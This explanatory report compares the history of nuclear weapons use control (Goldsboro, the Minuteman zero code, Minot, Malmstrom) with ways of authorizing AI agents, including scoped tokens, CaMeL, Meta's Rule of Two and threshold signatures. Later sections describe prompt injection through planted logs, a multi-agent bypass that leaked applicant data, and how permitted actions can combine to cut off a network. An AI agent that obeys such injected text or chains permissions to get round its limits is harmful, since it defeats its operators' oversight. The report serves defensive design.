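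Use-control features, like safety features, differ between weapons, so there is no one standard set of locks to copy. According to the Department of Defense, some weapons have a command disablement system, which lets people deliberately make a warhead inoperable, and some have an active protection system, which destroys critical parts automatically when it detects tampering. Others have neither. The choice of features depends on where a weapon is, who might get hold of it and how quickly its crew must be able to respond.

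## How well have the nuclear controls worked?

As far as anyone can tell from public records, no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authority. That record covers about eighty years, including decades when the United States kept many weapons overseas and on alert. The record is good, but it is only limited evidence that the controls work. Few people have had both the chance and the wish to misuse a weapon, so the locks may rarely have faced a real attempt. Governments also keep many near misses secret. The National Security Archive thinks luck played a part, and it quotes a Sandia safety official's view that the risks "cannot ever be really known".

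Eighty years without an accidental detonation is also weak evidence that the risk was as low as intended. A review in the late 1960s set a limit on accidental detonations of one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). If the true risk had been 1% a year, ten thousand times the limit, the country would still have had about a 45% chance of eighty years without a detonation (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45).

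Officials have nevertheless relied on the clean record. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers could not work out how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had detonated accidentally, there was time for more studies and gradual improvements. The engineers found this disturbing and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

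### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell from it. The crew had left both in the "safe" position, but the breakup triggered mechanical steps that normally required a person. One bomb came down by parachute, went through most of its arming sequence and landed almost intact. Sandia's investigators concluded that only its arm/safe switch had prevented a detonation. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it completed fewer steps, but the impact turned its switch to "armed". Damage to the switch's contacts was one reason the bomb could not detonate.

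Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had saved the country from catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). The switch worked on the first bomb, but switches of the same type had failed in other incidents.

Three years before the crash, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate first. At Goldsboro, a single event operated several of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

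### Eight zeros

Goldsboro tested safety features, while the best-known dispute about use control concerns the codes for Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a code of eight zeros. By his account, the Air Force worried more about delaying a valid launch than about an unauthorized one. In January 2014 the military told the House Armed Services Committee that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

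Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 technical manual, the Air Force told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the land-based missiles. The history describes a 1977 program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. He complains that the Air Force's statement to Congress did not mention this change.

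Blair chose the passages, but they are specific and support his most important point, which is that even a random code would have given little protection against a crew that already had the code in the same room as the launch controls. Similarly, a permanent credential for the base-wide cutoff would give little protection against a network agent that held it, however long the credential was.

One officer could not have started a war with the zeros alone. HuffPost, citing the Air Force's museum, notes that a launch also required locked safes, verified codes and simultaneous key turns. But these barriers depended on people, and Blair says that crew members routinely slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule. Strategic Air Command added the new code partly to make up for relaxing that rule, so that one officer could sleep while the other stayed on watch.

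### Minot, 2007

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Nobody involved knew the warheads were there. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The bomber was to carry two racks of missiles without warheads. Staff at Minot replaced one rack with another in the movement plan, but the documents crews used each day still listed the original pair, one of which still had its warheads.

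The crew that opened the storage building should first have checked every missile, but did not do so properly. The crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should then each have verified the payloads, but none did. At Barksdale, a crew that followed the procedure found the warheads, but by then the missiles had been unguarded for hours.

These shortcuts had developed over years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but to save time, crews had begun hitching up the trailer while the check was still under way. Placards and orange cones had once marked racks without warheads, but Minot had replaced them with a single sheet of paper. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant looking at the missile. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and serial-number check each time bomber weapons changed hands, and its inspectors had missed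 the changes in practice.

Four checks protect much less when one mistaken belief can lead every crew to skip them. If each check misses a warhead once in 100 times, independently of the others, all four will miss it once in 100 million times (0.01^4). But if on one move in 1,000 every crew believes the missiles are harmless and skips the check, the chance of failure rises 100,000-fold, to about one in 1,000. These rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board suggests that a shared belief of this kind may explain the missed checks.

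Software can fail in the same way. If an inventory lists the air traffic control computer as a spare laptop, a policy gate and a human approver who rely on that inventory may both let the network agent isolate the computer. Copies of one AI model may also share an error.

No code lock failed at Minot, because nobody tried to arm a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported another incident at the base, in which missile crew members fell asleep while they were supposed to be watching a container of codes. The locks on the container held, and the Air Force found no compromise of the codes.

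### Malmstrom, 2014

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers who would launch Minuteman missiles shared answers to monthly proficiency tests, possibly from November 2011 to November 2013. At a March briefing, the Defense Department (2014) said that investigators had substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed. Agents on an unrelated drug investigation, not inspectors, discovered the cheating when they found test answers on officers' phones.

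General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the force, said that the cheating had never put the safety or security of nuclear weapons at risk and that none of the officers needed the answers to pass. The passing score was 90%, but the officers felt they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Fear of failure also kept them from admitting and correcting their weaknesses.

This matters for the two-person rule, which depends on each person's willingness to stop or report the other. Five of the 79 officers had only known about the cheating and kept quiet, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. The rest had sent, received or asked for answers. The case shows that colleagues who are supposed to watch each other can share a reason to hide something, but it is little evidence of whether these officers would have joined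 an unauthorized launch, which is far more serious than cheating on a test.

Outside reviewers missed the problem too. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* dates from April 2013, when the cheating was apparently still going on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* quotes the board calling the Air Force's nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission".

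### Two theories of the record

Scholars disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters in systems like this. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and faults spread before anyone can stop them. High-reliability theorists, many of them at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and argued that organizations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes.

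Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He sided largely with Perrow because of the close calls he found and the failures to learn from them, even though the clean record seemed to favor the optimists.

One of his cases is the crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber near the early warning station there so that its crew could report what had happened if the station went silent. The bomber on that duty crashed with four nuclear weapons aboard and scattered radioactive debris. None of the weapons produced a nuclear explosion, but the bomber, a backup meant to clarify a warning, had brought them close to the station. Sandia had warned in 1959 that an accidental detonation might look like the start of a nuclear war.

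Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability theorist, replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said his own group had described how some organizations achieved unusual reliability and had never claimed that their methods could rule out accidents. If so, the theories conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how often accidents happen and the other concerns whether they can be eliminated.

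Official inquiries found evidence of both competence and neglect. The Defense Science Board believed that the nuclear forces had performed competently for decades and saw "little mystery" in how they could do so again. But it also found that the Defense Department had received credible warnings of decline for at least ten years and had done little about them. Sandia had also warned in 1974 that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed repair or retirement, and officials mostly delayed. The Secretary of Defense did not stop the peacetime loading of one suspect missile on alert bombers until 1990, after pressure from Congress and the press. Careful management probably reduces the risk of accidents, but it is harder to sustain after a long period without one.

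### When extra safeguards backfire

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding people and equipment to protect against failures can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. His example was the rush to hire guards for nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons. First, a common-cause failure can defeat several safeguards at once, as when a new guard turns out to be working with the attackers. Second, guards can shirk because each relies on the others. Third, people who feel safer can take greater risks, which is known as overcompensation or overconfidence.

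Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the warning but shows how much the result depends on assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that everyone keeps 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness each time a guard joins. If *n* guards are each effective with probability *p*, and one effective guard is enough, the chance that the force succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

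| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column, adding a third guard does harm, while in the last, adding a fifth does no harm but helps very little. Nobody has published data on which column is closer to the truth. Bunn also points out that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor does less damage among twenty guards than among five. He recommends settling the question with exercises in which mock attackers test real guards.

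Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-cause failure could make adding guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not produce the effect. A simulation cannot show how often this happens at real sites.

Inspections raise a similar problem. About three and a half years after the Minot flight, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, as Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*. The Malmstrom investigation later found that constant inspection and testing had alienated the crews. Someone designing approvals for an AI agent should therefore ask what each new approver will check that the others do not.

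### How much "always" is worth

The armed services objected to safety devices as well as code locks. When Sandia's engineers described the flight sensors in missile warheads as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1959 the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, wanted a "point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. A Sandia study that year called nuclear safety a matter of "playing percentages".

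The balance was different at sea. For some weapons on ships, the Navy had a local commander hold a removable part until the decision to fire. Stevens reports that this was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have made them less ready. A lock that needs an outside code is also less useful on a submarine, which is hard for an enemy to seize, and riskier, because the crew may be hard to reach by radio. American submarines therefore relied for decades on requiring several crew members to cooperate. But a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have caused an unauthorized launch, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

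The United States eventually required an outside code for its submarines, but Britain did not. According to public accounts, a British crew can launch without a code from ashore, and the safeguards are naval discipline and the need for several people on board to cooperate. Each prime minister also writes a sealed letter telling the submarine's commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attack on London might destroy a code held only there, so Britain accepts more risk of misuse by a crew to make retaliation more certain.

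The "always" side has also had lapses. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed that President Bill Clinton's authorization codes were missing for months, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). If Shelton was right that a launch would have been impossible without them, the country lacked a working deterrent for those months and most people never knew. A count of unauthorized detonations would not include such a failure.

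### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force decided he did not need to know, removed him from training and eventually discharged him.

The system of codes does not resolve his question, because the codes control the people below the President. Authenticators and paired crews do not test the judgment of the person who gave the order. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2017 that only the President can authorize nuclear use, "after consultations" with advisers. Knight-Boyle writes that those consultations are optional.

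Requiring a second approval at the top would address Hering's concern, but it would also let one more person block a valid order, perhaps with only minutes to decide. The network agent has a similar gap, because anyone who can rewrite the policy gate's rules can authorize any cutoff. That gap is easier to close, since rule changes can usually wait for a second person's review.

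## Can scoped credentials work like use-control codes?

The closest software equivalent of a use-control code is a scoped credential, a digital token that permits only stated actions on stated targets for a stated time. If the network agent needs a fresh token each time it isolates a machine, and the switch that connects the machine to the network rejects any command without one, an agent without a token is in roughly the position of a crew that has a locked weapon but not the code. The comparison works well for a single action but less well for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day, because permitted steps can together produce a result that nobody would have permitted.

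### Capabilities and ambient authority

Scoped credentials descend from the capability, an idea from the 1960s. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) worked out how a computer should run several programs at once. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the field, credits them with introducing the word "capability" in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program that holds a capability for one file can use only that file.

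Most computers instead check which user is running a program and let the program do whatever that user may do. This is called ambient authority, because the program has all its user's permissions and doesn't have to specify which one it is using for each request. An agent running under an administrator's login has ambient authority over the whole network.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about the trouble this causes. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it acted for both the company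 and the user, and nothing tied each permission to the party that had supplied it. An agent steered by a planted log entry likewise uses the operator's authority for an intruder's purpose.

*The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture on Hardy's problem, describes a fix in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file with its own limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler. A launcher with no right to open the billing file can't pass it to the compiler, and the compiler never uses its own permissions to look up a file name that a user typed.

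Mark Miller and others later applied this principle to whole programs, in an approach they call object capabilities. A component can act on something only if it created that thing or if another component passed it a reference. Reviewers can work out the most damage a component could do by tracing the references it might obtain. For an agent with an administrator's login, they would have to consider the entire network.

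### How a holder passes on less than it has

A credential can be narrowed by action, target, time and number of uses. It is also useful if the holder of a broad credential can make a narrower one for a helper. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an efficient way to do this. A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict by adding conditions, called caveats, which later holders cannot remove.

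The method uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with text to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). A holder can narrow the token without contacting the issuer. To add the caveat "isolate only", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "isolate only") and discards *s*₀. Adding "machine 42 only" gives *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "machine 42 only"). The helper receives the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. It could add a third caveat by using *s*₂ as a key, but to remove the second it would need *s*₁, which it never received. The device that holds *K* repeats the calculation, compares the result with the signature and checks every caveat.

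Madden (2024) shows that macaroons can carry the usual fields of OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. He also lists reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a formal standard.

OAuth has its own method, token exchange, in which a service sends its token to an authorization server and receives another for the next step. The service can request fewer permissions than it has. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that these tokens can record who is acting for whom, but the standard doesn't force authority to shrink at each step. An agent could therefore pass all its permissions to a sub-agent, even if the token accurately recorded the delegation.

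### A token for one machine

The network agent concludes that an intruder controls machine 42, a laptop. The agent requests a token from a token service, which runs on a separate computer and holds the keys. The service looks up machine 42 in the inventory, confirms that it is an ordinary workstation and issues a token. The agent sends the token and its command to the switch, and the switch makes five checks.

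| Limit | In this token | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate | Refuses any other command |
| Target | Machine 42 | Refuses a command that names another machine |
| Time | 60 seconds from issue | Compares the expiry time with its own clock |
| Uses | One, with a unique serial number | Remembers the number and refuses it a second time |
| Holder | This agent | Requires proof that the sender has the agent's private key |

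The switch needs to store each serial number only until the token expires, because it rejects expired tokens anyway. An accurate clock matters more. If the clock is 30 seconds slow, a 60-second token lasts 90 seconds. If it is more than a minute fast, the switch rejects every token, and the agent cannot isolate anything during an attack.

The token is better than a permissive action link (PAL) in one respect, because it doesn't need a limit on wrong guesses, which in a PAL can also lock out the weapon's owner. A token's signature can be far longer than a PAL code. An intruder who tried a million signatures a second for the full 60 seconds would have less than one chance in 10^30 of guessing a 128-bit signature. The switch can therefore ignore wrong guesses, so nobody can disable it by entering them.

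Muruaga's design includes a similar token for dangerous actions. It scores each action with a weighted sum of its irreversibility, its reach and the sensitivity of the data. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the agent needs a single-use approval that is mathematically bound to the exact action, its arguments and the session. For example, an approval to isolate machine 42 can't be used to isolate machine 43.

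All of this works only if the agent has no other way into the switch. If the switch still accepts an administrator's password and the agent has that password, the agent can bypass the token. Many switches cannot check tokens, so an organization would have to put a gateway in front of them and keep the switches' passwords away from the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this enforcement point, between the agent and the outside system, as the boundary of authorization.

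### What the standards provide

Existing standards can express much of this token, but they were not written for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies two assumptions in OAuth that agents break: that a person is present to consent, and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to bring back ambient authority, either by letting the agent replay the user's own token or by giving it a permanent key with broad access.

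*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes separating the user from the agent. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token that authorizes it to carry out tasks. A service can then check both the user's identity and the agent's delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, goes further in limiting permissions. A delegate could never have more permission than the party that delegated to it, and services would have to validate the entire delegation chain. The proposal recommends time limits but does not require them.

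The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI models to tools, limits where a token works more strictly than what it allows. Its June 2025 rules require an agent's software to name the server each token is for, and they forbid that server from forwarding the token to another service (Model Context Protocol, 2025). tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) criticizes the rules for leaving developers to work out how the server should then act for the user on other services. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that naming the server and checking the name when the token arrives are both "still widely omitted".

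Authorization remains optional under the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Authorization* (2025) also exempts tools that run on the same computer as the agent. These tools take their credentials from their environment instead. This is convenient on a programmer's laptop, but it would build ambient authority into a network agent.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol makes longer tasks easier. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says that software asking for more permissions partway through a task should keep the ones it requested earlier. This saves repeated requests, but the agent's authority can grow during the task. With the one-use token, by contrast, the agent has no authority over machine 42 before the request and none a minute later.

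The National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project based on existing standards such as OAuth. One possible test case is an agent that analyzes security information and either recommends or takes action, which describes the network agent well. The paper consists largely of questions, the hardest of which is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

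### CaMeL

The switch in the example would still isolate machine 42 if a planted log entry had tricked the agent into making the request. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this part of the problem.

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads only the operator's request and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as logs or email, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, calls the tools, and labels every value with its source and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that a policy checks these labels before each tool call and allows or denies the call. The labels are called capabilities in CaMeL, but they are attached to data, not held by the agent as keys.

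If an operator asks the network agent to isolate every machine that has contacted a hostile address, the privileged model might write a program that fetches the logs, extracts the matching machines and isolates each one. A planted log entry cannot add a step that disconnects the base. It could still put the wrong machine on the list, so the policy might require a second source for any machine name that came only from log text.

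CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in tests, but evaluators disagree about how much it reduces performance on ordinary tasks. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and payments, in which testers plant hostile instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. In a run that *SecureClaw* (2026) reports, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that task completion collapsed when the policy checks were on. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model.

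*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using systems of several agents, each protected by CaMeL. The protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs used no security policies, so the figures reflect only the effect of committing to a plan in advance. Adding real policies would probably lower the completion rate further. CaMeL also takes more computing. For the median AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as for an unprotected agent.

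Planning in advance suits routine work better than an investigation. The privileged model must write its program before it sees any log entries, whereas a human defender would read a few and then decide where to look next.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when one protected agent gives instructions to another. They asked three agents to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent. Although every agent followed its own rules, the third treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the details to an outside address.

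The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels on the data. In a benchmark with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and zero with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that benchmark even without protection, so the benchmark cannot measure what CaMeL adds for that model.

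### Meta's Rule of Two is not a two-person rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of powers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

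Meta's rule has a similar name to the two-person rule, but it doesn't require two people. An agent with only two of the three properties can run unsupervised. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as one person's approval or another reliable check.

The network agent has all three. It reads logs that an intruder can write to, works inside a sensitive system, and isolates machines. Accepting only trusted inputs would defeat its purpose, since the evidence of an intrusion is often text that the intruder produced. Its designers could allow the session that reads logs only to recommend an isolation, and have a separate check decide whether to issue the token. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, as it is in much of network defense. It also warns that the rule does not protect against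 an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves a warning without reading it.

### Where the match with a PAL fails

The one-use token shares the two most important features of a PAL: the authority comes from outside, and the thing being controlled enforces the limit. Neither feature depends on the requester behaving well.

A PAL, however, guards one well-understood function, while the effect of isolating a machine depends on what the machine is doing at the time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions are authorized. Naming the target in the token makes the authorization more specific, but someone still has to know what the target is, such as whether machine 42 is only a laptop.

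Agents would also need codes far more often than missile crews, who may serve for years without receiving a real launch code. An agent on a large network might need 500 tokens a day. If the token service wrongly grants one request in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad token is about 39% in a day (1 − 0.999^500) and 97% in a week. No one could examine that many requests as carefully as a nuclear order, so software will issue most of the tokens. A service that grants every well-formed request adds a log and an expiry time but little restraint. To restrain the agent more, the service has to check something the agent does not control, such as an alert from a separate sensor.

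The most serious difference between scoped credentials and use-control codes is that actions permitted by separate credentials can combine into a forbidden one. Suppose a base reaches outside networks through two gateway computers, each able to carry all the traffic. Isolating one is harmless while the other works, so a token for either might be reasonable. But an agent that gets both tokens can use them to cut off the base without using the cutoff command.

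*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation cumulative if a monitor can recognize it only by relating a request to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent tries to send money to a prohibited recipient. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that actions can be forbidden in combination even when each one is permitted. A permissive action link (PAL) avoids this problem because no series of other permitted acts is supposed to arm the weapon.

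### Limits on a whole sequence

Designers can reduce the number of decisions by offering the agent fewer and larger actions. The agent might get a single "quarantine workstation" tool instead of low-level switch commands. This tool would not work on gateways or servers, and would always leave a channel open for reconnection. Designers can study that one action closely, as weapon designers study arming. But grouping many different actions under one broad label would be a mistake. In one of Muruaga's tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and 14 of those fell into the same category as the legitimate task, so the gate could not distinguish them from it.

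A budget limits the total effect of an agent's actions. If the agent may isolate five machines an hour, it would take 80 hours to isolate all 400 machines on a base. In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent inherits whatever its parent has already used, so an agent cannot reset the count by delegating. But the count covers only a single session, and Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can get around it by spreading the work over several sessions. The switches or the token service should therefore keep the count for the whole network. The same limit would also slow the response to a real attack. Isolating 50 infected machines would take ten hours unless someone raised the limit.

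An ordinary budget would not stop the agent from isolating the two gateways, because that takes only two actions. For such cases, Muruaga's gate keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each request against what the agent has already done. In tests that assumed an attacker already controlled the model, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The gate also missed 60% of attacks that needed only one permitted action. On AgentDojo, the whole system lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the risky actions, and by 13.9 when nobody did. Muruaga designed the system being tested, but the effect of removing one pair is a useful warning about incomplete lists.

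Information-flow rules cover combinations that nobody has listed, because they track data from its source and restrict where it may go, however many steps it takes. CaMeL's labels work this way. A rule could bar anything in a classified log from reaching an outside address, whether the agent emails it, copies it into a report first or passes it to another agent. Such a rule would not protect the gateways, because the agent can isolate them without moving any secret data. That danger depends on the state of the network, so the token service has to check whether the other gateway is still working before it issues a token.

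Writing the rules takes more effort than checking actions against them. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' actions with formal logic, found that single actions were easy to judge but combinations were hard. The solver added negligible delay, but the designers had to define the vocabulary, write the policies, allow for legitimate exceptions and test the results. Someone would have to repeat part of that work whenever the network changed, whereas a PAL's designers can finish theirs before the weapon leaves the factory.

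Pandey and colleagues tested a cumulative limit on disclosure in an agent that shared calendar details. Without the limit, the agent disclosed more than the user had agreed to in over a third of runs. Checking whether each action suited the task made little difference, but the cumulative limit prevented every failure and blocked none of the legitimate runs. They also prove that some violations can't be detected from any single run. If an agent offers different meeting times depending on a private reason that it should ignore, each offer looks proper by itself, and the dependence shows only when two runs are compared. A monitor that watches one run at a time must either miss these cases or raise false alarms. The alternative is to withhold the private reason from the agent, but then the agent can't use it even where it might have helped.

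## Can cryptography make an action depend on several approvers?

The token service that lets the network agent isolate a laptop holds the keys for every action it can authorize. Whoever controls the service could therefore authorize cutting off a whole base without anyone else's approval, which puts too much trust in one computer. Cryptography can divide this power by making the base's gateways accept the command only when enough people have signed it, whereas a permissive action link checks a single code.

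However, a signature shows only that someone used a key. In February 2025, thieves used three valid signatures to steal about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The signers approved the transfer because their screens showed them a different transaction.

### Splitting a secret

Three padlocks can enforce a rule that any two of three officers may open a cabinet together. Each officer carries keys to a different two of the padlocks, so no officer can open all three alone. The method becomes impractical for larger groups. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a textbook problem in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist.

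Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. For a 2-of-3 rule, the curve is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, meaning each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17.

Suppose the secret is 5. A dealer picks a slope at random between 0 and 16, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3*x*. The three officers receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14) as their shares. The first two officers can combine their shares to calculate the slope, (11 − 8)/(2 − 1) = 3, and then the value at zero, 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs would recover the same number.

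An officer who has only (1, 8) learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If it were 12, the slope would have to be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. The officer's chance of guessing the secret is therefore still 1 in 17, as it was before the dealer handed out the shares, and a faster computer would not improve it. Real systems use far larger primes, some 76 digits long. A rule that needs *k* people uses a curve that *k* points determine.

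### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing alone doesn't fully protect a signing key, because once the officers combine their shares, some computer holds the whole key and could sign anything with it. In Shamir's example, a machine for signing company checks accepts any three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the check and destroys the copy. The company has to trust the machine to destroy it.

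A threshold signature is a digital signature that can be made only when a set number of key-holders take part, and nobody has to assemble the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one widely known method, in which each signer uses a share of the key on their own device and sends out only a share of the signature.

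This works because the key enters the signature through a sum, which several people can calculate in parts. In simplified form, the signature is *z* = *r* + *cs*, where *s* is the key, *r* is a fresh random number, and *c* is a number computed from the message and some public values. The first two officers' shares recover the key through another sum, 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Each officer can therefore calculate one part of the signature separately:

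- The first officer computes *z*₁ = *r*₁ + *c* × 2 × 8.
- The second officer computes *z*₂ = *r*₂ − *c* × 11.

If *c* is 4 and the officers pick 6 and 9 as their random numbers, the two parts are 2 and 16 modulo 17, and their sum is 1. One person with the whole key and a random number of 15 would get 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 1 modulo 17. The random numbers prevent each part from revealing the share used to compute it. The full protocol gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message, which blocks a known way of forging signatures.

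FROST takes two rounds. In the first, each signer publishes commitments to the random numbers it will use to sign. In the second, a coordinator sends the signers a message it has chosen, and they return their parts of the signature for the coordinator to add up. The signers' own software has to check that the message is one they should sign.

The whole key may still have existed earlier on one computer, if a dealer generated it there and then split it. The signers can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, but FROST users can choose either method. Connolly and colleagues also state that their document is not a standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has a separate program for evaluating threshold schemes.

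### Signatures compared with an approval button

A multisignature arrangement is simpler. Each approver has their own complete key, and the target counts the valid signatures. In an ordinary approval workflow, by contrast, people click a button and a server then acts with its own credential.

| Arrangement | What the target checks | Who could act alone | Can the target tell who approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
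| Shared key, rebuilt for each use | One signature | Whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the key | No |
| Threshold signature | One signature | Nobody, unless a dealer kept a copy of the key | No |
| Multisignature | Several signatures from different keys | Nobody, unless they can change the list of accepted keys | Yes |
| Approval button | The server's credential | Whoever controls the server | Only if the server reports it truthfully |

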